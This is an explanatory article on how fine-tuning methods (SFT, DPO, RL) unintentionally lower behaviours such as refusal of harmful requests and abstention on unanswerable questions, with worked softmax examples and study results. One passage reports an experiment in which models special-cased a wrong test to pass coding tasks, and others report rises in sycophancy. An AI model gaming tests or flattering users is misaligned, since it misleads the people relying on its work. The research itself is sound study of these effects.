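# How Fine-Tuning Suppresses Behaviours Unintentionally, and How Training Objectives Interfere

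## What it means for fine-tuning to lower a behaviour

Fine-tuning is any further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, reason at length or work in a field such as medicine. The training usually does what they want, but it also changes behaviours that nobody meant to change, and some of these become rarer. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two nouns fits a sentence. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 96% to 81%, although the puzzles have nothing to do with such requests. The direction of the change is also hard to guess. Of the six fine-tunes they tested for refusal, four lowered it and two raised it.

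### The stages of training

A chat model is trained in several stages, each with its own objective. An objective is the quantity a training step optimizes, which can be a loss, a reward, or one term of a combined reward. OLMo 3, an open model family, is a convenient example because its developers released the model as it stood after each stage, so outsiders can test every version.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next in a text. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the OLMo 3 base model was trained this way on 6 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more from a second data mix. The resulting base model continues text, whether or not the continuation helps anyone.

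Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on different data. Each example contains a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. The loss is the negative log-probability of the response's tokens, and it includes only responses in the dataset.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This differs from training a model to imitate the preferred responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's technical report, describes a test in which further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered every evaluation score. DPO on the same responses, paired with rejected ones from a much weaker model, brought strong gains in maths and code.

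In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be another model or a program that checks whether the answer is right. Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, often the model as it stood when RL began. The combined objective is then to maximize

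average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β sets the price. The KL term is the average, over responses y that the model itself produces to a prompt x, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero while the two models agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that were unlikely under the reference. The charge depends on how far the distribution moves and takes no account of which behaviour moved. Trainers also compute it on the training prompts, so a shift that shows up only on other prompts costs nothing. OLMo 3's RL stage had no KL penalty at all.

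### Behaviour rate and suppression

A behaviour rate is the share of sampled responses, on a fixed set of prompts, that show a given behaviour. With n prompts and K responses to each,

r(M) = (responses that show the behaviour) / (n × K)

The starting model, M, is the model just before the training under study, and its rate of the behaviour, r(M), is the starting rate. Training suppresses the behaviour if r(M′) < r(M), where M′ is the model afterwards. This definition doesn't specify whether the model keeps the underlying ability. Erasure, the loss of the internal information itself, is a stronger claim and needs other evidence.

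The measured rate of a behaviour depends on which responses are counted in the denominator. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark of eight unwanted behaviours. It excludes refusals when scoring hallucination, since a refusal contains no claim to check, but includes them when scoring dangerous content, where refusing is the right answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hallucinates on 40. After fine-tuning, it refuses 50 of the same questions and hallucinates on 20 of the rest. The hallucination rate falls from 40% to 20% if refusals are included in the denominator, but stays at 40% if they are excluded.

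Falls in a behaviour's rate are easier to interpret in percentage points or as a fraction of the starting rate. A fall from 90% to 60%, for example, is 30 percentage points, or a third of the starting rate. EMERGE tracks increases, so it divides each change by the largest possible increase, 1 − r(M), where r(M) is the starting rate. That formula gives −3 for the same fall, which is hard to interpret.

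### Below which rate?

When people say that fine-tuning pushed a behaviour "below its pre-training rate", they may mean below its rate in the pretrained base model, or below its rate in the starting model, which may already have had plenty of fine-tuning.

Chat models refuse harmful requests much more often than base models, but base models refuse some too. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions, counting a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not turning everything down. If further fine-tuning lowered a chat model's refusal rate from 90% to 60%, the model would lose a third of its refusals but still refuse more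 often than the base models did on average. Reporting only one of these facts could make the same training run look alarming or benign.

The 48% figure may not hold for other prompts, models or questions. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a lot, and a check in the discussion under their post supports this. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt opened with a line describing a helpful, polite assistant. Many of those refusals were what the post calls incompetent, meaning that the model claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to fulfil it. On a different set of harmful questions, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found base rates of 48.0% for Llama-3-8B, 35.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.6% for Mistral-7B.

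The source of these refusals is partly unclear. Newer models may have learned them from ChatGPT replies in their pretraining data, but LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the time. Some developers now deliberately teach safe behaviour during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes synthetic text that teaches refusal, and reports that attacks succeeded on 11% of attempts against the resulting base model, compared with 44% for a standard one. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) likewise reports a fall from 9.9% to as low as 1.0% before any SFT. Because base models differ in this way, the rate of a behaviour has to be measured for each one.

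The two readings give different answers for OLMo 3, a real pipeline. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsafe answers at each stage. On the AILuminate prompts, it was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% for the final instruction-following model. On SORRY-Bench, the figures were 39.0%, 3.0% and 3.9%, though the rise from 3.0% to 3.9% is small given that the study sampled only one response per prompt. The later stages therefore reversed some of the safety gain from SFT, at least on AILuminate, but the final model remained far safer than the base.

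Neither comparison shows what in the training caused a drop. To find the cause, a researcher needs a matched control, which is a second fine-tune with the same prompts, format and settings but without the content under test. Twelve of the thirteen training sets in EMERGE have one, with the same prompts and well-behaved responses in place of bad ones. The control models' behaviour barely changed, so Domingues and colleagues can attribute the rise in bad behaviour to the responses. By contrast, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found a large change even without the content of interest. It gave a starting model and several fine-tunes of it identical conversation histories, each with seven rejections. The starting model misbehaved at a rate of 64.7%, and every fine-tune misbehaved less. Even the version with neutral narration had a rate 16.3 points lower. A researcher who compared only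 one of the other versions with the starting model would probably have credited its content with the whole improvement.

Here is how the comparisons fit together for the chat model that dropped to 60%, with an invented control that ends at 65%.

| Compare the 60% with | Rate | What the comparison settles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | Whether the behaviour became rarer during this training |
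| Pretrained base model | 48% | Whether the model now shows less of the behaviour than pretraining alone gave it |
| Matched control | 65% | Whether the content of the data caused the fall, or similar training without it would have done much the same |

On these numbers, 25 of the 30 lost points would have gone anyway.

### Four outcomes that look alike

A behaviour can have a low rate after fine-tuning because the model never learned it, another behaviour displaced it, the model lost the ability to produce it, or the model became generally incoherent. Only some of these are suppression in an interesting sense, and the rate alone does not distinguish them.

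Fine-tuning can only suppress a behaviour the model already had, so a low rate after training is evidence of suppression only if the rate before training was higher. In EMERGE, thirteen training sets that induce bad behaviour in other models barely changed Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate was 13.5% before training and 13.7% after. A reader who saw only the later figure might conclude that something had suppressed the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had little effect on the model, because their method trains small add-on matrices (LoRA), and in this model's unusual architecture those matrices reach the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

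Displacement means that the model could still produce a behaviour but does something else first. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture. On sensitive questions, models with alignment training tended to refuse more, but the average score on the answers they did give rose from 0.476 for base models to 0.637 after SFT and 0.658 for the final versions. That fits a model that could still answer the refused questions correctly, but it isn't proof, because a model that refuses the questions it would have got wrong would show the same pattern.

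When a model has lost an ability, it tries the task and fails. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The model may have forgotten how to do arithmetic, or training on multiple-choice questions may have left it answering in a form the maths scorer cannot read. Their repair method recovers most of this kind of loss by removing part of the weight change. This moves the model back towards its starting weights, so the recovery cannot show that the fine-tuned model still had the ability.

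General incoherence is the outcome that is hardest to detect from a behaviour rate. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that researchers deliberately trained to have a known quirk. Both display the quirk about 71% of the time, but one chats normally while the other breaks down into repetition when a user sends it an ordinary message. Incoherence can distort a comparison in either direction. If garbled replies stay in the denominator, nearly every behaviour appears to fall at once. EMERGE avoids this by dropping them, but the remaining replies may not be typical, since fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's share of coherent replies by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

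### Unintended drops and interference

Some training is meant to suppress a behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), for example, starts with models fine-tuned to misbehave and tries to remove the misbehaviour with SFT, RL and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted examples. A drop in a behaviour is unintended when the trainers did not aim for it. This includes cases where they aimed for the opposite, as when preference training meant to strengthen refusal leaves a model that refuses less.

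Papers often report an unintended drop in a good behaviour as a rise in the bad behaviour that replaces it, because researchers tend to count the bad one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ran a group of role-play prompts 50 times each through an OLMo model before and after its DPO stage. Harmful replies rose from 39.3% to 70.0%, so harmless replies fell from 60.7% to 30.0%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user to please them, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through RL.

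Interference occurs when progress on one objective worsens performance on another, or weakens a behaviour that no objective covers. It is one possible explanation for suppression, which is a measured drop in a behaviour, so the drop can be real even if the explanation is wrong.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small neural network that had learned one set of addition facts rapidly lost them while learning a second set. They called this catastrophic interference. The network stored all its facts in the same weights, so changing the weights to learn new facts could disturb the old ones. Abro and Tahir connect their results to this work and add that the usual fine-tuning objective has no term for preserving unrelated abilities.

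Whether two objectives interfere can also depend on the order of training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on refusal, which means declining harmful requests, and on abstention, which means declining questions whose answer the model does not know. Models trained on refusal first refused harmful requests well but lost much of their general capability and gave fewer correct answers. Models trained on abstention first learned to decline in both situations without these losses.

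## Why raising one response lowers others

The probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible replies to a prompt add up to 100%, so training that makes one reply more likely must make others less likely. Which replies become less likely depends on how the model turns its internal scores into probabilities, and on whether the training only supplies examples to imitate or also penalizes some responses.

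### One training step on four replies

A model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of option i and the sum runs over all options. Because every logit appears in the sum, an option can lose probability while its own logit stays the same.

In SFT, the loss on one example changes each logit by

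Δz_i = η × (target_i − p_i)

where η is the step size, and the target is 1 for the option in the example and 0 for every other option. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive this update for a simple classifier in which only the last layer learns.

Suppose that a prompt has four possible replies, each treated as a single option. The model gives a full answer 50% of the time, a brief answer 30%, a question back to the user 15% and a refusal 5%. One training step on the full answer, with a step size of 2, changes the four logits by +1.0, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. This step size is far too large for real training, but it makes the effect easy to see. The new probabilities are about 80.9%, 9.8%, 6.6% and 2.7%. The refusal loses nearly half of its probability, although the training data contained no refusals. Its logit fell by only 0.1, and most of the loss comes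 from the rise in the full answer's logit, which increases the sum used to normalise all four probabilities.

A real model builds replies token by token from shared weights instead of having a separate logit for each whole reply, so a training step on one response also changes other responses that the network processes in a similar way. Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a step into parts. The two that matter most here are the gap between the target and the current prediction, which drives the change, and a measure of similarity, which determines how much the change affects another response.

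Experiments on small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) tested this by training on 5,000 examples and tracking the probability of many responses outside the training set. Rephrasings of the training responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings of words became less likely from the start. The explanation is that training on a response also raises the probability of similar ones, but this effect weakens as the model's predictions get closer to the training response. Competition for probability then outweighs it. A behaviour that resembles the training data could therefore be more common than before training at an early checkpoint and less common at a later one.

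Throughout training, the model kept becoming more likely to answer a question with the correct answer to a different question in the training set. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT strengthens some hallucinations.

### SFT pulls a behaviour towards its rate in the data

The same update also predicts what a whole dataset does to a behaviour. Say that the model shows the behaviour at rate p, and that a share q of the training responses show it. Those responses push the behaviour's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and the others push it down in proportion to p. The average change is

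η × [q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = η × (q − p)

which is positive if the behaviour is more common in the data than in the model, and negative if it is less common. The push disappears when the two rates match.

So examples meant to teach a behaviour can make it rarer. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a developer fine-tunes it on a dataset of similar requests in which 70% of the responses are refusals. Most of the examples demonstrate refusal, but q − p is −0.2, so training pulls the refusal rate down towards 70%. The same dataset would raise the rate of a model that started at 50%. This is a simplification, because a model can learn a different rate for each kind of request if it can tell which kinds get a refusal in the data.

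An experiment on reward hacking is a hard test of this idea. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing the task properly. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, used coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong test as a special case, which counted as a hack.

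GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. Keeping only the honest solutions and checking them by hand left 146 training examples. One fine-tune used these examples with the original system prompt, and another used the same responses with the encouragement to hack removed from the prompt.

No response in this dataset contains a hack, so q is zero, and the simple formula predicts that hacking will fall in any model that does it at all. Hacking did fall with the original prompt, but with the changed prompt, GPT-4o-mini hacked more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind. Training other OpenAI models on the same responses with the changed prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with.

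The likely reason is that the responses contain reasoning as well as code. Half of the reasoning traces mention the test cases, and 32% state an intention to pass the tests, even though the final program is honest. GPT-4o-mini wrote these traces under a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests. Without that prompt it would presumably mention tests less often, so training on the traces makes reasoning about tests more common, which can lead to hacks. If this is right, training on the honest programs reduces hacking, most strongly in a model that hacks a lot, while training on the reasoning increases it, most strongly in a model that rarely thinks about the tests.

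That would explain why the sign changes with the starting rate, but nobody has confirmed it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test it, and the post's author agreed in the comments that this would be valuable. Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a related model's outputs even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. The experimenters think this may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which was trained on its own outputs. It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because every model they tested hacked more after training with the changed prompt than after training with the original one.

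The fine-tune with the original prompt works like a matched control. Results differ from this control in the same direction for every model, but they do not differ consistently from the starting model. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. A follow-up post, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that an appropriate contrast in the other direction reduces this kind of behaviour. In that contrast, the model gets less encouragement to misbehave when it writes its responses than when it trains on them.

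### Penalties and the squeezing effect

DPO and RL also lower the probability of chosen responses. In the four-reply example, penalizing a reply means taking its SFT step with the sign reversed. The other three replies do not necessarily share the probability it loses, as the table shows for the same step size of 2.

| Reply | Start | Train on the full answer | Penalize the refusal | Penalize the full answer |
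|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 50% | 80.9% | 64.2% | 18.6% |
| Brief answer | 30% | 9.8% | 25.8% | 55.3% |
| Question back | 15% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 20.5% |
| Refusal | 5% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 5.6% |

Penalizing the refusal lowers its probability by less than 5 percentage points, but the full answer gains 14. The rest of that gain comes from the brief answer and the question, although the training did not include either. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The penalty raises every other option's logit in proportion to that option's current probability. The full answer's logit rises by 1.0, the brief answer's by 0.6 and the question's by 0.3. The brief answer and the question still lose probability because the sum in the softmax grows by a larger factor than their terms in it.

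For small steps there is a simple condition. When training penalizes option y, another option i gains probability only if

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y

The sum of squared probabilities is large when a few replies hold most of the probability. Here it is 0.365, so penalizing the refusal sets the threshold for gaining probability at 0.315. The full answer is above the threshold, and the brief answer, at 0.30, is just below it. Penalizing the full answer puts the threshold below zero, so all the other replies gain, as the last column shows.

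The condition matches a result from Ren and Sutherland, who prove that in the simple classifier, penalizing an option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. If all options start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally. More of the others fall the more the probability is concentrated on one option and the less likely the penalized option already was. In language models, many others usually fall, because only a few of the many thousands of tokens are plausible at any point in a text.

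Their experiments with DPO show the same pattern. Nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they tracked the tokens that the model ranked first at each position. The log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than SFT raised that of the responses it trained on. More SFT before DPO made the probability of the other responses fall faster, as one would expect if SFT concentrates the distribution.

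Ren and Sutherland also tried a remedy: running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts penalising them. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The drawback is that the model is first trained to imitate responses that people rejected, including any harmful ones.

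### Combining penalties with positive examples

Most training that penalizes some responses also rewards others, and the two effects interact. When a preferred and a rejected token follow the same text, the parts of the update that cause squeezing cancel. The preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls by the same amount, and the other logits don't change. But two written responses share the same preceding text only up to the first word where they differ. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate after that point if the responses are dissimilar, though they leave the full analysis to later work.

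Some of that later work limits what one can conclude from a single step. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues took the responses of a fully trained model and calculated, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the positive and negative parts of the training update each moved the model towards those responses or away from them.

With penalties alone, the negative part steadily steered the model towards its final responses, in line with the squeezing account. In DPO, the positive part did most of the steering on prompts like those in the training data, and the negative part had no clear steering effect. On prompts from a different dataset, DPO's negative part steered the model away from its final responses early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, two common RL methods, the negative part steered the model away from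 its final responses throughout training. Squeezing may still occur at individual steps, but it doesn't reliably predict the outcome of a whole run.

In RL, squeezing may also reduce the variety of a model's responses. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, trained a maths model with GRPO, which samples several solutions to a problem and favours those that score above the group's average. They argue that when one solution is already much more likely than the others, penalising unlikely wrong solutions raises its probability further instead of helping other correct ones. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts did not keep rising with more training. This result is consistent with squeezing, but a general loss of randomness would also produce it, and Huo and colleagues regard squeezing as one cause of that loss.

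*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same step-by-step analysis to SFT, DPO and GRPO. Its experiments on language models stop at 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is an open question.

### How DPO can lower both responses

The DPO loss for a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

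where π and π_ref have the same meaning as in the KL penalty, the reference is usually the starting model, and β is a scaling constant. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) rises from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the quantity in square brackets grows. That quantity is the margin. It measures how much the preferred response has gained on the rejected one since training began.

The margin can grow even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −150. The margin grows from 0 to 40 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to produce the preferred response.

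In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or long responses, or to the SFT that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-word responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten choices of prompt, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained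 Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT.

A large fall in a response's probability can be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained probability were other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". If the behaviour of interest is agreeing with the statement, training may have hardly changed how often the model agrees.

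### The role of similar embeddings

The single-word result is surprising because the two pushes compete at the same position. The preferred word would be certain to gain probability if each word had an independent logit, but in a language model the logits are linked. The network summarizes the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each word, the unembedding. A word's logit is the inner product of the two, so when training changes the hidden embedding, it changes every logit at once.

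A toy example with one number in place of each vector shows how "Yes" can gain. The unembeddings are −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never", so the number roughly measures how negative each word is. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of 2 − 3 = −1. If it moves by exactly −1, the logits change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" gains one point on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains four points on "No". Subtracting the unembeddings of two similar words removes most of what they have in common, which here is their negative meaning.

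Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the probability of "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for very small training steps, assuming for simplicity that training can set each hidden embedding freely. The more the preferred word's unembedding overlaps with the rejected word's, the less the preferred word's probability rises, or the more it falls. The words that gain most have unembeddings that point in the direction of the preferred word's unembedding minus the rejected word's.

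For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well, since each position in a response has its own. Razin and colleagues turned their result into the centred hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The score is high when the two sums point the same way and the rejected sum is long. In the exact theory, each pair of positions has its own weight. Razin and colleagues found that these weights are mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one.

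To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the response pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. The groups were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

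A weakness of CHES is that it partly measures length. In current models, the inner product of two hidden embeddings is almost always positive, so a long rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version when they applied the score to safety training.

### The fall in refusals, and the repair

In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. For each request in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from each model and used a judge model to label them as refusals or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the better one. They then ran DPO on these pairs solely to make the models refuse.

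Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. A model can learn from such a pair which refusal is better written, but not whether to refuse. DPO has to separate two responses with very similar embeddings, much as with "No" and "Never". When Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusals fell as they had on the full dataset.

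Squeezing alone is a poor explanation for this result. It should be strongest when the model would hardly ever write the rejected responses, but here the model wrote both responses itself.

Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. These pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred responses, also prevented the fall on the full dataset, though it raised refusals by less than filtering did. Replacing the model's own responses with more varied ones from other models, labelled by human raters, also prevented the fall without any filtering.

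### What researchers have found since

The refusal result is about two years old and comes from small models of its time, but displacement is still an active problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for DPO and similar methods. *ACPO* (2026) also reports it in a vision-language model, where it tracked DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference. The reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the rejected responses ended near −25. On DPO's usual scale, zero is the reference model's level, so the preferred responses would still be more likely than at the start, despite the decline from their mid-training peak. That is a milder problem than the one Razin and colleagues defined.

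Displacement doesn't always make a model worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO improves generation despite displacement. It attributes displacement to the implicit reward's lack of normalization, which prevents the loss from fully accounting for responses outside the training pairs. It also finds that displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens, and proposes an extra term whose corrections act mostly on unlikely tokens.

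*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. Other penalties can replace it, each defined by a function f of t, the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. A penalty can resist displacement only if f does not have its lowest point below t = 1. The KL penalty uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t ≈ 0.37, so ordinary DPO fails this condition. The paper proves that the condition is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Its alternative loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in tests on a few models and datasets.

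Researchers agree less about which training pairs to use. Filtering by CHES keeps pairs that the model represents very differently. However, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, finds that squeezing arises when the rejected response is an easy negative, one that the model can already tell apart from the preferred response. DPO reduces its updates on such pairs automatically, though often by too little. A developer who filters for distinct pairs may therefore avoid the displacement caused by similar representations but still get displacement from squeezing.

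Filtering also discards most of the data, 95% of it in the refusal experiment. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, introduces training pairs in order of difficulty, and it did better on Llama-3-8B than two earlier fixes that add a term to the DPO loss. That comparison used UltraFeedback, where displacement is often benign, so it doesn't show whether keeping difficult pairs would be safe when both responses are refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also keeps the ambiguous pairs, but uses them only as evidence about which direction improves the model, without applying the DPO loss to them.

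## What happens to behaviours the reward does not score

Developers often use RL to train models to reason in maths and code, with a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Most of what a response contains does not affect this reward. An honest "I don't know" gets 0, just as a confident mistake does, and a rare correct solution gets no more than a common one. The model can therefore abstain less often, find fewer rare solutions and give less varied responses while its average reward rises.

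### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly if it tries. Trying earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0, even if the model is right only once in a thousand attempts.

RL turns this difference into a steady push. If the model abstains with probability a, its average reward is (1 − a) × p. With one logit for abstaining and one for answering, a training step changes the abstention logit by

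Δz = −η × a × (1 − a) × p

where η is again the step size. The change is negative whenever p is above zero. For a given a, it is largest on questions that the model usually gets right, where less abstention does no harm, and it shrinks to nothing on questions that the model can't answer. Training on solvable problems therefore never pushes directly on unanswerable ones. If abstention on those falls too, the model has carried over a habit of answering from problems where answering paid off.

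A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores p − c × (1 − p) on average, so abstaining is better when p is below c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should abstain whenever it has less than an even chance of being right.

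### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much RL with a plain correctness reward reduces abstention, which they call refusal. They used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" in the answer box if it did not know the answer.

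The test questions came from three datasets. The researchers built the first, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), by having OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini edit solvable problems until they had no answer, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. People verified the 246 problems in its test set. The other questions were 600 unanswerable word problems from an older dataset, UMWP, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live.

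Abstention rates fell for every model on every test set, in some cases by more than 80% relative to the rate before training. The starting rates were already low, with models abstaining on no more than about a fifth of unanswerable questions on average. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, the rate fell from 30% to 8%, a relative drop of 73%. After training, the rate was below 10% for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set.

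All of these rates are probably lower than a human reader would give, because a response counts as abstention only if the answer box contains the exact phrase. A model that points out the missing number and then boxes a guess counts as answering, and so does one that boxes "not enough information".

### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones from SUM. The reward on these problems was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The table shows abstention rates on the two maths test sets.

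| Model | SUM, standard RL | SUM, 10% mix | UMWP, standard RL | UMWP, 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 4% |

The two runs for each model used the same method and prompt format but differed in whether any training problem rewarded abstention. RL itself therefore doesn't explain the loss of abstention.

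A large share of unanswerable problems teaches a model to give up on solvable ones, unless it learns to distinguish them. Suppose a share u of problems have no answer and the model can't tell which. Abstaining then earns u on average, and attempting earns (1 − u) × p, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem that has an answer. Abstaining is better when p is below u / (1 − u). With a 10% share, that threshold is 11%, so the model gains by abstaining only on problems it would nearly always get wrong. With a 30% share, the threshold is 43%, and with a 50% share, abstaining is better on every problem the model might get wrong.

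The results roughly follow this pattern. With half of the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable benchmarks fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. With 10% unanswerable, accuracy on most benchmarks fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models.

Training on a mix with 10% unanswerable problems hardly changed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's behaviour. With 30%, the model abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its accuracy on solvable ones. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the model may have written "I don't know" so seldom that the smaller share gave RL too few abstentions to reinforce.

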